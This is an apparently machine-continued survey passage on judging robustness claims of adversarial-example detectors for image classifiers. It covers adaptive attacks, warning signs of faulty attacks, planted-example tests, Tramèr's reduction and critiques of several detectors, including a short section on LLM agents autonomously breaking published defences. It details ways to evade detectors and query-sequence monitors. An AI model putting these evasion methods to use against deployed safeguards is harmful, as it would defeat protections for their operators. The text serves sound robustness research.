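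Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate part of the design of adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that experts' attacks reuse the same building blocks, such as loss functions, optimisers and ways of replacing a layer that obstructs gradients. Their program searches combinations of these blocks for the one that works best on a given defence. It matched or beat AutoAttack on nearly all of the 24 defences tested, and on 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. The search can only find attacks that its blocks can express, so it can't add the detector's score to the loss if none of the available losses contains it.

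A language model that reads the paper and the code could in principle write the missing loss. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether such agents can break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another, built on a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code, where an agent first has to work out what the program does.

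These results come from models available by early 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do. Even those agents broke some real defences without an expert designing the attack, so the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated was already too general. A tester can check an agent's success by running the saved images through the full system. When an agent fails, someone still has to find out whether it attacked the right objective.

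## Checking the attack and judging the robustness claim

When an attack on a detector fails, either few images can get past the system or the attack was too weak to find them. The measured robust accuracy looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester can look for results that a working attack would not produce, try the attack on a system that is certain to be vulnerable, or compare the claimed robustness with that of the best classifiers.

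### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has not optimised properly:

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attacker can take the same first step and then keep improving, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so the gradients are probably misleading the attack.
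3. An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails. Such an attacker can turn the image into anything at all, including a picture of another class.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not. If random points succeed, the adversarial region is large, and useful gradients would lead to it.
5. A much larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so extra room can only help a good attack.

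For the fourth sign, they suggest trying at least 100,000 random points. If one point in 100,000 is adversarial, that many draws will find at least one about 63% of the time. Finding none is weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial images can make up a far smaller share of the allowed perturbations and still be easy to find with a gradient-based attack.

When a system includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if it both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The third rule still holds, because the attacker can submit a clean picture of another class that the system accepts. Checking the fifth rule often exposes an attack that ignores the detector, because a larger budget lets PGD make more conspicuous images. For example, the NSS detector recognised Granese and colleagues' gradient attacks more easily at about 32/255 than at about 8/255.

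Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not catch every case, but designers of random defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of sound gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues, who developed the defence, had reported none of the five signs.

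Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack with gradients averaged over 25 draws. The table gives their results at 4/255 for three ways of adding noise to the weights.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | nothing to average |
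| One noise strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add at least 9 points of robust accuracy. When the attack used EOT, the noisy networks were 3 to 8 points less robust than the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, six of which were transformers.

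The five signs all come from comparing attacks with one another. If noise weakens all the gradient attacks by a similar amount, the iterative attack still beats the one-step attack and a larger budget still helps, so nothing looks wrong. An attack can therefore be faulty without showing any of the signs, though any one of them is good evidence of a fault. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks and acknowledge that even this would not cover every case.

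### Planting an adversarial example

A tester can learn more by running the attack where an adversarial example certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a case out of the defence itself. For each clean image, the test has five steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more points on its edge.
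2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the values in its last hidden layer.
3. Replace the network's final layer with a new one that has two classes. Train it to put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image.
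5. For comparison, try roughly as many random points as the attack made queries.

Each edge point is within the budget and has a different label from the clean image, so it is an adversarial example. The rest of the network stays the same, including anything in it that spoils gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since some weak attacks fail only because the logits are very large or very small. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack must score at least 0.95 to pass.

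The test has to be hard enough to separate good attacks from bad ones. With the usual setting of one edge point and 999 inner points, the new boundary can pass very close to the edge point and leave only a tiny adversarial region. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the distance between the boundary and the edge point on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. As the region shrank, random search, the designers' PGD attack and APGD all succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. FAB had also been the strongest attack on the real defence, leaving 0.71% robust accuracy, compared with 8.16% for APGD and 32.32% for PGD, so the test separated it from the two weaker attacks.

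The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version of the test and ease it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does almost as well, passing the test is no evidence that the attack is strong. A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be more difficult to find than any adversarial example in the real system.

#### Two versions for detectors

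For a system with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. In the regular version, they leave the detector unchanged and redraw the edge points until it accepts them, which guarantees that an image achieving joint success exists. Some attacks, such as logit matching, need a clean image from another class to imitate, so they also supply accepted points from outside the budget and train the new layer to give them the same label as the edge points.

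An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the regular version, because the detector's designer tuned it for the original classes and it may reject very few images in the new two-class problem. In the inverted version, the planted example is one that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a misclassified image that the detector also rejects. If an attack always fools the classifier and the detector happens to accept 95% of its images, the attack would score 0.95 on the regular test and only 0.05 on the inverted one. An attack has to pass both, because only an attack that can control the detector's decision in either direction will pass both.

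Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to 13 published defences, three of which had detectors. The original evaluations of 11 of them failed. Nobody had broken two of these 11 before, and in both cases the low scores led to a real fault:

- A detector by Yang and colleagues examines the classifier's inner activations. The designers' attack had ignored the detector, and it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues added feature matching to PGD, which raised the score to 0.99. Robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 99% to below 12%.
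- A training method by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. The evaluation code let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the attack was working on a moving target. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. Sen and colleagues' attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier when it was already wrong. The planted classifier never mislabels a clean image, so this mistake had no effect in the test. For a defence by Zhang and Wang, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

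An attack with a failing score can still refute a robustness claim. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below 0.95. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot detector, which succeeded on nearly every image at a 5% false-positive rate. A stronger attack probably exists, but this one already refuted the claim. A low score matters most when an attack has failed and the designer presents that failure as evidence of robustness.

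The test also has to be adapted to each design. Replacing the final layer is easy in an ordinary network but harder in a classifier that compares an image with its nearest neighbours or uses a generative model. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of unusual defences to write their own versions of the test.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A reader can sometimes judge a robustness claim without running an attack. Tramèr proved that one can build a robust classifier from any robust detector, so a strong claim about detection implies one about classification.

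Suppose a system with a detector is robust on image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$. It accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier has to label everything, including images that the system would reject. Given an input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. If the system accepts $\hat x$, return the system's label.
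2. If not, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is right about every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the system accepts it. The search may instead find some other accepted image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

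$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon .$$

The system labels every image correctly that it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct too.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance halves. In this example, the pixel's value is 100 and the detector is robust to changes of up to 8. An attacker moves the pixel to 104, and the system rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of that value, from 100 to 108, where any accepted value has the right label. If the attacker could move the pixel to 106, the search would run from 102 to 110. It would miss 100 and might find an accepted image at 110, which is more than 8 from the original, so the detector's robustness wouldn't guarantee the right label.

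The argument applies to each image separately, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$, with rejected clean images counted as failures. A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector for distance $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label, but its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

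Nobody could run the constructed classifier in practice, because the search in its second step is intractable when the detector is a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this makes the result surprising, because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained classifiers already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but make errors on new ones.

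#### Fourteen detectors compared with the best classifiers

One can check a claim by comparing the system's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ with that of the best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows seven of the 14, including detectors by Miller, Raghuram and Jha and their colleagues. The claims are lower bounds, which Tramèr mostly derived from published error rates.

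| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed with the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
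| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

None of the papers behind the 12 implausible claims claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. His criticism wouldn't apply to a paper that claimed only that its detector catches the attacks it was tested on, but such a paper would make no claim about robustness.

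Raghuram and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their detector and reported that on MNIST it missed at most 5% of attacked images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often replace the image with a clean image of a different digit, which no detector should reject, so their attack must have been far from the strongest possible.

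Only the detectors of Roth et al. and Jha et al. had robustness claims that did not exceed the best classifier's. Logit matching with EOT nevertheless broke Roth et al.'s detector, which shows that a plausible claim can be false.

#### What the reduction leaves open

The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible or that any of the 12 claims is false. A detector might contain a breakthrough in classification. Unlimited computing at test time might also make robust classification much easier, which would make an impressive detector less surprising. Tramèr knows of no proof either way. He argues only that a claim of robust detection deserves the same scrutiny as a claim to have built a record-breaking classifier.

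Detection can still be easier than classification at the *same* budget. If the best classifier has 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, a detector with 79% at 8/255 would be consistent with that result, even though no classifier comes close to 79% at 8/255. Mathematically proven results fit this pattern closely. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%.

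The proof also requires a measure of change that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed. The comparison also has to use current classifiers. The figures in the table date from 2022 or earlier, and a claim that exceeded them then might not exceed the best results now.

### A detector that looks for a few large shifts

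Yun and colleagues' detector, from *A Few Large Shifts*, is a good test case because they ran several of these checks themselves. Its score, RLT, combines the reconstruction errors (RT) with the instability of the output (LT). Yun and colleagues rank each part against its values on clean images, convert the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and add the squares:

$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = \mathrm{RT_{norm}}(x)^2 + \mathrm{LT_{norm}}(x)^2 .$$

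The ranking has no useful gradient, because it changes in small jumps and stays constant once a value exceeds everything seen on clean images. They therefore used BPDA for this step and attacked the sum of the classifier's loss and the weighted score, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate. Each result is a share of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

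| Classifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD on the classifier alone | 99.27% |
| Ordinary | SimBA, 1,000 queries to the classifier | 97.62% |
| Ordinary | Orthogonal gradient descent | 33.70% |
| Ordinary | Weighted sum with BPDA | 20.72% to 23.39% |
| Adversarially trained | Weighted sum with BPDA | 93.32% to 93.57% |

Tramèr's comparison gives reason to doubt the top row. The ordinary classifier labels 92.49% of clean images correctly, and 99.27% of those is about 92% of all images. Subtracting 5 points for rejected clean images leaves about 87% at 8/255, well above the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at 4/255. The adaptive result of 21% to 23% does not raise the same doubt. It shows that the detector alone stops only a minority of well-aimed attacks, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this attack puts the detector under heavy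 stress.

Even that result may be too high, because the weight of 1 gave the strongest attack at every false-positive rate and was also the largest weight tested. At a 50% false-positive rate, robust accuracy was 74.83% with a weight of 0.25 and 68.53% with a weight of 1. A natural next step is to test a weight of 2 or more.

Their gradient measurements support the same conclusion. On 1,000 images that PGD had already pushed into a wrong class, they compared the direction that helps misclassification with the direction that lowers RT. The median cosine was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. If the two gradients were equally long, a weighted sum would advance both goals only for weights between 0.76 and 1.31, so two of the three weights they tried would have increased RT. This conflict explains why the attack is hard to tune, but it doesn't show that the gradients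 are accurate, because inaccurate gradients can conflict just as easily. Comparing the change in score that each gradient predicts for a small step with the actual change would test their accuracy.

SimBA, a black-box attack, did far worse than the white-box attack, which rules out one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. But SimBA queried only the classifier, so a gradient-free attack on the combined objective would test the detector much better. Yun and colleagues list stronger query attacks and restarts among their future work.

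#### With an adversarially trained classifier

The 93% figure is harder to judge. Replacing the classifier raised robust accuracy by about 70 points under the same kind of attack. Some of that increase is expected, because an adversarially trained classifier resists many attacks without the detector's help. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, such a classifier withstood PGD on about 63% of the images it labelled correctly. If Yun and colleagues' classifier behaves similarly, the detector must catch about four in five of the remaining images to reach 93%, even though the attack is trying to evade it, whereas it missed most of the images that fooled the ordinary classifier.

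If the adversarially trained classifier is right on 85% of clean images, the system's robust accuracy over all images is between 74% and 79%, depending on which clean images the detector rejects. The best classifier in Tramèr's study had 79% robust accuracy at half the budget. His comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the robustness claim is true. The claim is possible, but it would put a small network with a light detector close to the strongest classifiers of 2022.

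BEYOND, an older detector that compares altered copies of an image using a separate pretrained network, shows the same jump. At a 25% false-positive rate, its reported robust accuracy was 19.45% with an ordinary classifier and 93.20% with an adversarially trained one. The corresponding figures for Yun and colleagues' detector were 44% to 54% and 94% to 95%. With adversarially trained classifiers, these two very different detectors scored within about two points of each other, so most of the gain probably comes from something they share. That could be the classifier's own robustness or an attack that works poorly on adversarially trained networks.

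Zimmermann and colleagues' test could help decide between these explanations. A tester would plant misclassified images that the detector accepts around each clean image in the adversarially trained system, then check whether the weighted-sum attack finds them. LT uses the classifier's output, so the tester would have to refit that part of the detector after replacing the final layer. Nobody has yet tried hard to lower the 93%, so it is best read as an upper limit until someone runs this test or a stronger attack.

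### A verifier trained against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. If $\hat y$ is the class that the classifier predicts and $q$ is the probability that the verifier gives to a class, the detector's score is

$$A(x) = 1 - q_{\hat y}(x).$$

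The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns the predicted class a likelihood below that class's threshold. Training uses seven-step PGD attacks designed to fool the classifier and the verifier together, and trains the verifier to give the original label anyway. The attacks are also designed to imitate an "activation signature", a set of up to 256 internal values that distinguish clean images of a class from attacked ones. The finished system does not use the signatures.

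The evaluation meets several of the standards described so far. Every attack includes the detector's score, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that each attacked image stayed within the budget. They also attacked four simpler detectors using each detector's own score, and 97% to 100% of the successful attacks got past them. The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks that the verifier accepted, at false-positive rates of 5.1% to 5.6% on clean images.

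| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.23% | 56.90% | 51.30% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 57.50% | 56.80% | 51.20% |
| AutoAttack images refined by PGD, 8/255 | 57.10% | 55.97% | 51.33% |
| C&W, $\ell_2$ 3.0 | 95.63% | 94.53% | 37.60% |

These figures measure conditional evasion, but the attacks fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time, so joint success is almost as high. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with the verifier is roughly 43% to 45%. This improves on the simpler detectors, and is low enough that Tramèr's reduction gives no reason to doubt the result.

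It is probably still too high as an estimate of the worst case. Each attack targeted one wrong class, but an attacker who only wants an error can try all nine and keep any that works. The close agreement between the three $\ell_\infty$ attacks suggests that the optimisation has converged, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all three finish with gradient steps that include the detector, at the same budget, so a fault in the gradients could affect them all alike. A gradient-free attack on both networks would be more informative.

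The large $\ell_2$ budget partly explains why the $\ell_2$ results look alarming for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On a 32 by 32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the verifier saw in training. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept STL-10's original size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same change per value gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is smaller than the one used in training. That may be why the attack did worst on STL-10. Testing several $\ell_2$ budgets would separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the size of the budget.

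The paper's own comparisons show that the signatures do not make the detector more robust. Removing them lowered the share of PGD attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 from 57.23% to 51.07% and raised the AUC from 79.10% to 83.24%. The signatures mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Training against attacks on the verifier mattered most for robustness, and without it 99.80% of attacks got through.

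The verifier is therefore close to an adversarially trained classifier used to check a prediction, and it has similar limits. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps about 44% robust accuracy on all CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, which can aim for any wrong class. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results don't suggest that adding a rejection option improves much on adversarial training alone.

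### A detector of query sequences

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) defends against a different attacker, who cannot see inside the system and has to send it thousands of slightly different images. The detector stores past queries and looks for a sequence that resembles an attack in progress, rather than checking each image on its own.

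It works in two phases. In the first, it rounds pixel values coarsely, using a secret random shift, and compares randomly chosen strips of the image with strips from earlier queries. If enough strips match, it groups the queries. Frames from a security camera would match too, so the second phase examines how the classifier's output changes across a group of at least 15 queries. An attacker chooses each query using the answers to earlier ones, which makes the class probabilities drift. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation between successive values, and flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

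The detector had true-positive rates between 0.98 and 1.00 against five black-box attacks. Its average false-positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity. None of the five attacks was designed to evade the new detector, so the robustness claim depends on one adaptive attack, OARS. OARS first probes the detector to measure how much random noise makes two queries look different, then runs an ordinary black-box attack with that much noise added.

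Lee and colleagues tested two versions of OARS against only the first phase of their detector, using 20 images from each dataset. Neither version produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues argue that any adaptive attack would need so much noise that it would defeat its own purpose. On CIFAR-10, the noise level set by OARS was indeed about twice as high against their detector as against Blacklight, up to 13.7 in either direction compared with 6.5.

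The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The query limit was also tight. The two underlying attacks needed about 20,000 to 35,000 queries without any defence. When one of them succeeded against Blacklight, it needed 41,000 on average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack might work.

Blacklight also provides a check on the attack, much like a planted adversarial example. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a simple method of their own, so they knew that a good attack could succeed. OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so its failure against the new detector on that dataset is weak evidence of robustness. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because OARS succeeded against Blacklight there on 35% and 55% of images.

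The argument about noise also has a gap. The limit on visible change applies only to the final image, so the attacker can add noise to the queries and remove it before submitting that image. The noise slows the attack because each query gives the attacker less information. The argument further assumes that evasion means adding random noise, but in their own attack on Blacklight, Lee and colleagues changed one chosen pixel in each strip so that the strips no longer matched. The secret shift and random rounding should make this harder, but the tests used OARS, not an attack designed around the new rounding.

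An attacker might also let the queries look similar and try to evade the second phase instead. Shuffling queries that do not depend on one another, or mixing in harmless variations of the same image, could hide the drift from the Ljung–Box test. Nobody has reported such an attack on this detector, and a tester would have to run it against both phases together.

Tramèr's reduction does not apply here because it concerns systems that evaluate each input separately. The detector also has nothing to examine if the attacker builds the adversarial image on a substitute model and submits it once. Lee and colleagues mention substitute models as a way to evade an earlier detector, and the same method works against theirs.
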